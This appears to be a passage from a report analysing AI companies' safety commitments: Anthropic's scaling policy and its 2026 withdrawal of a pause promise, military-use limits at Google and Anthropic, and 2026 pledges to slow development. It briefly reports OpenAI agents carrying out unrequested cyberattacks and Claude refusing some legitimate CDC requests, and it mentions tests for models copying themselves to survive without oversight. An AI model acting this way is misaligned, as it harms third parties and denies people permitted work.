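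OpenAI has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law. The company can relax those voluntary practices more freely than the ones the law requires.

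### What outsiders could have checked

| Promise | What an outsider needed to know | When it became visible |
|---|---|---|
| No need for financial return (2015) | Whether OpenAI had taken on investors | March 2019, when OpenAI announced it |
| Nonprofit control (2019) | The legal terms, and whether staff would accept the board's decisions | The terms in 2019, the staff's response in November 2023 |
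| Assisting a safer rival (2018) | OpenAI's private estimates of its own and its rivals' progress | Not yet |
| 20% of computing power (2023) | The total secured and the amount delivered | May 2024, through former staff and anonymous sources |
| Conditions for matching a rival (2025) | Whether OpenAI had changed its safeguards, and its risk assessment | Only if OpenAI acknowledges a change, as it promised |

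Nonprofit control was the easiest promise to check because OpenAI had to put it in legal documents and could not restructure without dealing with two attorneys general. It is also the only one of these promises that outsiders clearly helped to preserve, at least on paper, when, in May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end that control.

The computing pledge would have been almost as easy to check if OpenAI had published how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and then reported each quarter how much of it went to safety research. The original announcement gave neither a total nor a schedule, and readers could have asked for both at the time, ten months before the team broke up.

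## Anthropic's promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In it, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, before the promise had ever led to a pause.

### How the 2023 policy worked

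Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level paired a degree of danger with the safeguards it required. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, which could give some dangerous information but not reliably enough to help an attacker much. A model reached ASL-3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

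Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights. It could release the model only if experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. If its safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release.

The tests had to give a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. It aimed to set the warning threshold at a sixth of the dangerous amount. If the danger began at 60 units, for example, the threshold would be 10. A model tested just below 10 units would not trigger the warning, but the next test would come just below 40, still short of 60.

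Anthropic expected these rules to be "difficult, binding constraints" and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's proposals for AI companies, it said the pause was perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its policy.

In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It could imagine loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI development bringing the world close to catastrophe. Outsiders could check whether Anthropic kept its promise to pause, but only Anthropic could enforce it, because its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint some of the company's directors.

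### How the promise changed

| Version | When Anthropic promised to pause | What it could do if a rival was less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards lagged behind its models | Nothing different, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Until it had the required security | Lower its own safeguards, while admitting the danger and lobbying for regulation |
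| 3.0, February 2026 | In two situations that depend on competitors | Continue |
| 3.4, July 2026 | In the same two situations, though it "would strongly consider" pausing in others | Continue |

Anthropic made its first important retreat in another footnote, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). The company reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because its own models would then add little to the risk. It had rejected that kind of reasoning a year earlier. OpenAI added its own clause about rivals' conduct six months after Anthropic did.

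Anthropic also admitted to small breaches of the first version. According to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The new version extended the interval between routine tests from three months to six. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) before building models that reached the level below. In May, the same month it began using ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection.

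These changes look like drift, since Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each one. But it published them all and followed the policy when that required real work. By May 2025 it could no longer show that the biological risk from its newest models was low, although it could not show that the risk was high either. It treated the models as dangerous, as its 2024 rules required in such cases.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, a threshold in its policy, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a much higher one and dropped the general promise to pause. Crossing the old threshold would not have forced a pause, though the timing looks suspicious. The policy would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with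 the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals, and to have a minimum level of security, which it already had.

### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends, for example, that any developer whose AI can automate AI research be able to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing its models. Anthropic itself promises to run ambitious security research projects, keep records of its critical development work and have AI search those records for signs of trouble. It also promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons.

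Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that the company describes as public targets, not "hard commitments". By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of them by launching its planned security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Starting projects is a modest achievement, but Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which covers its released models and the riskiest ones it uses only internally. The company must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it decides to proceed largely because rivals' models are dangerous too, the board and the trust must approve the report. It must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

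The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand a review and veto Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

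Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains these promises about competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
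| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protection is as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises requires a delay when Anthropic is level with a careless rival. The second promise suits an assurance game, but it will rarely apply. If Anthropic had four such competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence of safety, there would be only a 41% chance that all four would do so.

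The two promises to delay also depend on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic has revised twice. In July 2026 it decided that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the criterion for AI progress, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. This change could postpone when both promises take effect. The same update guaranteed an unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. But Anthropic must now tell the public whenever it removes something from a report.

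### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's main argument was that a careful developer could make the world less safe by stopping alone, because the least careful companies would then set the pace. It conceded that this situation did not yet exist. Gan's model of three racing labs only partly supports the argument, since the overall risk in the model still fell when one lab nearly stopped.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. It had found thresholds much harder to measure than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing did not prove that they would help someone build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available. Without clear evidence of danger, the company could not persuade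 others to act.

Governments had also moved slowly, and American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards on its own. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that SL5, the highest security standard in the report, was "currently not possible". But Anthropic now recommends roughly SL4, one level lower, as the industry standard, so the quotation does not show that Anthropic could not have met the standard it recommends.

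Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, made a stronger version of this argument on the forum LessWrong. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed thieves by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much.

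Karnofsky also thought the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgment. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would have to stop, so staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He did not think they had made any unreasonable decisions yet. This is a serious objection to any promise under which a company judges its own test results and is worse off if they are bad. Independent testing would also address it, while keeping the promise.

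Anthropic called the competition a collective-action problem, but Karnofsky did not see it as a coordination problem, because he believed that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. If these companies would not want even a joint slowdown, an agreement among willing companies would not be enough, and the case for regulation becomes stronger.

Karnofsky credited the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to misuse for weapons, because it gave many departments a shared goal that management had endorsed in public. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that this achieved much. He guessed that a determined attacker could still get dangerous answers from any company's model in about ten hours, though he said he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question. Anthropic said it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost,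 so it kept them, but it withdrew the promise to pause, which could have stopped its business.

### Had Anthropic bound itself?

Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He accepted that it had been easy to think the company was giving up that ability, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

Some employees had encouraged that impression. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reprints an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. After the change, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions, and had not promised that they would stay the same. Habryka recalled Anthropic employees telling him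 more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

Critics argued that people had relied on the promise when choosing jobs and deciding whether to support Anthropic. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what and who had relied on it. Most of the evidence consists of private conversations, so outsiders cannot measure how much people relied on the promise. But Anthropic had advertised the pause to a government as a leading feature of its policy, so it was reasonable to take the promise seriously.

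Several warning signs were visible before 2026. The published policy allowed the board to change it, and the 2024 footnote explained when Anthropic might lower its safeguards. Habryka had argued for years that protection from state-backed hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. Ruben Bloom, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, remembered employees saying in 2022 that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capability, though it later did. Mowshowitz conceded that the company may never have strictly promised this, but thought it must have known that people believed it had.

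The policy did have some binding force. Karnofsky began pressing for the rewrite in February 2025 and needed a year to get it, which gave opponents inside the company time to object. The delay could also matter if a competitor advanced suddenly, because Anthropic might not have a year to decide.

### Is an open withdrawal better than a quiet breach?

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compared three courses open to Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused when the time came, kept the promise and used the 2024 exception, or withdrawn the promise and explained why. Williams and Freund preferred the last, because they doubted that Anthropic would have paused and thought the exception would tempt it to understate the risk its own models added. Their first reaction had been rather negative, but the roadmap and risk reports partly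 changed their minds.

Mowshowitz agreed that withdrawing the promise early was more honest than breaking it later, and thanked Anthropic for doing so. He still thought the company had broken promises that people relied on, and had made future cooperation between companies and governments harder. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he also thought the company should never have published the policy and should be held accountable for publishing it.

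An open withdrawal is better for everyone who has yet to make a decision. Legislators can stop counting on the pause, and employees can reconsider where they work. Karnofsky thought regulators might fairly conclude that they could not leave safety to the companies. But the withdrawal does not help people who had already decided. Anthropic received goodwill for the promise from 2023 onward and withdrew it before making the main sacrifice it required, as Kydland and Prescott's work on time inconsistency would predict.

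The one advantage of using the 2024 exception, rather than withdrawing the promise, is that Anthropic would have had to announce that a particular rival's conduct had made the world dangerous and that its own models were part of the danger. Karnofsky expected nobody to respond to the announcement, and thought other companies would learn that they could scrap such promises once they became inconvenient. They could learn the same thing from the withdrawal, but it came before any emergency, when people had time to argue about it.

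Anthropic could also have offered promises that were easier to keep. Williams and Freund suggested a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's goals, or a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. They added that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign for strong rules more actively than it has.

Mowshowitz now trusts Anthropic's actions more than its statements about what it will do later, and credits the company for its stand in its dispute with the Pentagon. This adjustment is sensible, although a company's conduct in one dispute may not predict its conduct in another that threatened its whole business.

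### METR checks the first risk report

Anthropic published its first risk report with version 3.0 of its policy. The policy did not require an outside review of the report, but Anthropic asked for one. In May 2026 METR, the evaluation group, published its assessment of one section, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research.

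METR concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants, questions that were too coarse and a framing that could skew the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answering such surveys misjudge how useful AI is. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

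METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this judgment on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

The review is a good sign for the new system in one respect. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, and METR said publicly that the company's reasoning was inadequate. It did so even though it is not a complete outsider, having advised Anthropic on the 2023 policy under its former name, ARC Evals.

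Less encouragingly, the review appeared about three months after the report. Customers had been using the model throughout that time, and the next report could already have been due. METR could not have delayed the release even if it had found a serious danger. Under the old policy, an inadequate safety case was supposed to trigger stronger safeguards or a pause. Now it leads only to improvements in the report, unless Anthropic's managers decide to do more.

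### Did Anthropic start a race to the top?

Dario Amodei has long argued that Anthropic can improve the whole industry by setting an example that competitors feel pressure to match, which he calls a race to the top. If this works, one company's restraint could reduce risk by far more than that company's own share of it. Success would also help justify Anthropic's decision to build frontier models at all.

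Anthropic's best evidence is that other companies copied its framework. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones "within a few months". OpenAI published its first version in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, but Google DeepMind took eight months, until May 2024. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks by early 2026. Anthropic also says some companies now use filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. The filters are better evidence than similar documents because they concern what the companies do.

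The order of events does not show that Anthropic caused the others to act. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Companies imitated Anthropic | OpenAI and Google published similar frameworks after Anthropic did |
| Governments pressed them | Britain was urging companies to adopt such policies in 2023, and some companies published theirs only at the Seoul deadline |
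| The same people spread the idea | Karnofsky and METR developed and promoted it in 2023, before Karnofsky worked at Anthropic, and staff move between the companies |

These causes probably worked together. Anthropic may have shown governments that a framework was feasible, and governments may then have pushed slower companies to write one. If so, Anthropic's example would not have spread without official pressure.

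OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their promises to pause, as the Future of Life Institute's index recorded. Williams and Freund had feared that other developers would use version 3.0 as an excuse to lower their standards without becoming more open in return. Version 3.0 cannot explain OpenAI's clause about rivals' conduct, which is ten months older. Anthropic's 2024 footnote came before that clause and could have influenced it, but METR had suggested similar wording to developers in 2023. Under METR's version, a company could continue only after it had tried every other way of reducing the danger from its rivals. Both companies may have drawn on METR's idea or reacted to the same competition.

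The same kind of evidence supports crediting Anthropic's example with the spread of frameworks and blaming it for the spread of exceptions, and it is weak in both cases. Karnofsky has moved away from the idea that companies compete over the wording of their policies. He now expects a few committed companies to do something visibly good and the rest to feel pressure to match it.

The 2026 policy offers a better test of this idea. Risk reports are a poor indicator because, as Williams and Freund note, California and the European Union already expect companies to provide much of the same information. No law requires a detailed safety roadmap in which a company publicly grades its own progress. If OpenAI or Google published one soon after Anthropic, without recently hiring the people who wrote Anthropic's or taking the idea from METR, imitation would be the most likely explanation. Internal emails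 or testimony showing that managers published it because Anthropic had would be stronger evidence. Those records could also show whether managers elsewhere cited Anthropic when they weakened their own promises.

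## Limits on military use at Google and Anthropic

Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the US military could use its models in February 2026, the same week it withdrew its promise to pause. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from all federal work. Google announced broader limits in 2018 and removed them in 2025, before any such dispute.

### Google's list and its removal

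Google was the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of its employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and dozens resigned the following month, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google then said it would not renew the contract. Days later, in June, Google published its AI Principles, which it called "concrete standards". They listed four kinds of application it would not pursue:

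- technologies likely to cause overall harm, with an exception where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to injure people or directly help to injure them
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google's ban on weapons was close to a commitment, because an outsider could recognise a violation such as a missile guidance system. The other three bans left much more to Google's judgment. The list might not have ruled out Maven, since software that picks out objects in drone footage has uses besides targeting. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

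A staff protest led Google to decide to leave Maven before it published the list, so the pledge required Google to give up little more at the time. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

In February 2025 Google replaced the principles with three general ones, about innovation, responsibility and collaboration. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, said that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". It argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security. The post did not mention that Google had removed the list of forbidden applications.

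The belief that democracies need AI weapons to deter their enemies could be sincere, but it is a poor reason to drop the rule on surveillance, which should do little to restrict a democracy that respects international norms.

Google has since turned down some military work and accepted other work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. In April it reportedly agreed that the Pentagon could use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed a letter opposing such a deal, but Fortune (2026) reported that Google's leaders "dug in", unlike in 2018.

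The agreement reportedly gives Google no veto over how the Pentagon uses its models, according to Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026). In Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, a spokesperson said Google still believed that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The 2018 list was closer to a commitment than this statement of intention. The drone contest shows that Google can still refuse work without a written rule, but outsiders cannot predict when it will.

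### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for them always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which also describes how the relationship broke down.

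In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. This second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which contradicted the first. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

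| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with it |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws |
| 26 March | A federal court in California temporarily blocks the February orders and one designation |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation |
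| 27 August | The California court rules that the measures before it were unlawful |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic hostile. Two days after writing it, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found Hegseth's decision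 reasonable.

According to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the government maintains that the designations are separate actions and that the California ruling therefore does not undo the one the appeals court upheld. The request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

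The lawsuit also revealed evidence about Anthropic's motives. In emails to Michael that began in December 2025, Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He later gave much the same reasons in public. This suggests that Anthropic did not invent its reasons for the press, although a careful executive might expect such emails to become public.

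Anthropic's limits were less absolute than the public argument suggested. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon could call the company to ask for an exception. The limit on weapons also depends on Claude being unreliable now, so Anthropic could drop it without contradicting itself when its models improve.

### What the refusal cost

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's reported annual revenue in early 2026. If Anthropic had risked only the contract, a small improvement in its reputation could have made up for the lost revenue, so an insincere company might also have refused.

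Hegseth's threat made it much more expensive for Anthropic to keep its limits. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 10% of its annual revenue at the early 2026 rate. But Anthropic made these projections while suing for relief, and the court blocked most of the measures within a month.

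Anthropic has said that the designation cost it billions in lost business, but it has not published figures that outsiders could check. The losses on record are smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. The losses may grow. Since the September ruling, lawyers have advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

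The gains are harder to estimate. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen, but investors had many other reasons to value the company more highly, and Lin noted that her order had protected it from the worst effects. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The refusal may therefore have helped Anthropic recruit from its rivals, but there are no public figures for how many people it hired or customers it won as a result.

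To break even, Anthropic would need about 0.5% more revenue if it lost only the contract, and 10% more if it lost $2 billion. A 0.5% increase is plausible, but a 10% increase is much less so. Anthropic's refusal on 26 February, after Hegseth's threat, is therefore better evidence of sincerity than its resistance during the earlier negotiations. Its managers may have expected the courts to protect them, but even if they saw only a one in four chance of losing $2 billion, the expected loss was $500 million, five times the most the contract could pay in a year.

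This is a costly signal, unlike Google's 2018 pledge. Google's employees were resigning over Maven when it made the pledge, so continuing the work might have hurt the company more than stopping.

### Who took the work

Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater". By the end of April, xAI and Google also had deals for classified work, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

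Anthropic's refusal therefore did little to limit what the military could do. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, Anthropic's limits prohibited nothing the department wanted to do, and if it isn't, the department can ask another company for those uses.

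Suppose four companies could each do a job for the military, and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is about 6%. If one is certain to refuse, that chance rises only to 12.5%. As with Schelling's whalers, one company's restraint achieves little if enough others don't hold back.

Anthropic may still have had some effect. Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", so the military may have had to use a less suitable model for a time, and replacing Claude took work. The dispute also drew public attention to contract terms that companies and officials usually settle in private. However, the government's response may have made other companies less willing to refuse. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Google accepted the Pentagon's terms two months after the designation, but it had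 abandoned its own list a year before, so it might have accepted them even without that fear.

### Should a supplier set the terms?

The government has a serious argument that does not depend on Anthropic being disloyal. Unlike company executives, military commanders answer to elected officials, so a supplier that restricts lawful operations takes over part of a decision that belongs to the public. Thayer (2026) made this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the Trump administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military cannot base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential product.

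An officer under attack cannot wait while someone calls Anthropic for an exception to its usage limits. Models can also refuse legitimate work, as the ordinary commercial version of Claude did in 2025 with some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The appeals court's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

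Anthropic's limits could not have caused such a shutdown because they existed only in the contract, according to evidence that the government did not rebut in California. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, or alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government later argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. But it conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people cannot inspect, so its case rested on distrust of the company.

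A rule that allows every lawful use gives no more protection than the law does. For instance, buying and combining large amounts of data about Americans could be legal and still amount to mass surveillance if an AI system can analyse all of it.

The government's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. But the argument does not justify Hegseth's attempt in February to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence.

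### Does keeping one promise predict keeping another?

Anthropic accepted a serious risk to keep its military limits but gave up its promise to pause in the same week. Keeping that promise would have required something very different from the company.

| | Limits on military use | Promise to pause |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic had to do | Refuse two uses by one customer | Stop training more capable models |
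| When it had to pay | Within days, at a fixed deadline | At an unknown date, perhaps within two years |
| What it stood to lose | A contract, and possibly a tenth or more of its revenue | Possibly its place among the leading developers |
| Who could tell if it gave way | The Pentagon, which would have had the new contract | Mainly Anthropic, which judged its own test results |

Anthropic defended withdrawing its pause partly by arguing that less careful companies would carry on without it. The same reasoning would have supported signing the Pentagon's contract, because other companies were ready to take the work, but Anthropic did not sign.

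Anthropic may see refusing to help with mass surveillance as morally different from pausing. A company that refuses has kept out of the surveillance even if a rival helps instead, whereas a pause is worth little unless it reduces the danger to everyone. A less flattering explanation is that pausing would have set the company back much more. On either explanation, Anthropic is more likely to keep narrow limits on its own conduct than promises that would let its rivals overtake it.

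Google removed its ban on weapons after more than six years, so even a narrow limit may not last. Of Anthropic's two limits, the one on autonomous weapons is more likely to be dropped, because the company has said that this limit depends on how reliable Claude is. If Anthropic drops it, outsiders should ask for test results that show what has improved, and check whether the company set its standard for reliability before the Pentagon made its next offer.

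## The 2026 pledges to slow AI development

In the second half of 2026, the leaders of the largest American AI companies said publicly that the technology was advancing too fast. A promise to slow down is harder to keep than a refusal to help with surveillance, because a rival may overtake a company that slows alone. Most of what they said in September would not have slowed any company. But OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some training that autumn, and Anthropic let outside evaluators study its pace of development.

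### A request from employees

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior researchers at Google.

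The signatories asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown itself. They made no promises of their own, explaining that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

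Signing probably carried little risk for most employees, since some of their bosses had signed too. Their support still matters, because a developer can do very little without its staff, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023 when most employees threatened to quit over the firing of Sam Altman. A chief executive who wanted to slow down now knew that many colleagues had publicly asked for that option.

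### One Saturday in September

During the summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave the incident as one of two reasons why companies had to slow down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

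Amodei thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He added that pacing did not mean halting, and that progress would "still seem fast". His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
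2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to letting in evaluators. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

His rivals responded the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at lunchtime that companies needed to pace frontier development. In the evening, Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through.

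Altman called the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to address AI safety. In an interview released that Saturday, he announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

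The leaders had other reasons to make these statements. Congressional elections were 51 days away, many legislators wanted to act against AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning to make the most advanced systems illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. A company that did not intend to slow down could therefore have gained by endorsing the essay.

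That night, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, effectively dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was an election stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to obtain rules that favour established companies.

Sacks's test is too strict as a test of sincerity because, in several of the race models, a company that wants everyone to slow down will still race if it expects its rivals to race. But a company that fails the test has given outsiders no new reason to believe it, and Sacks's dare at least drew attention to what companies do.

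### The White House Accord

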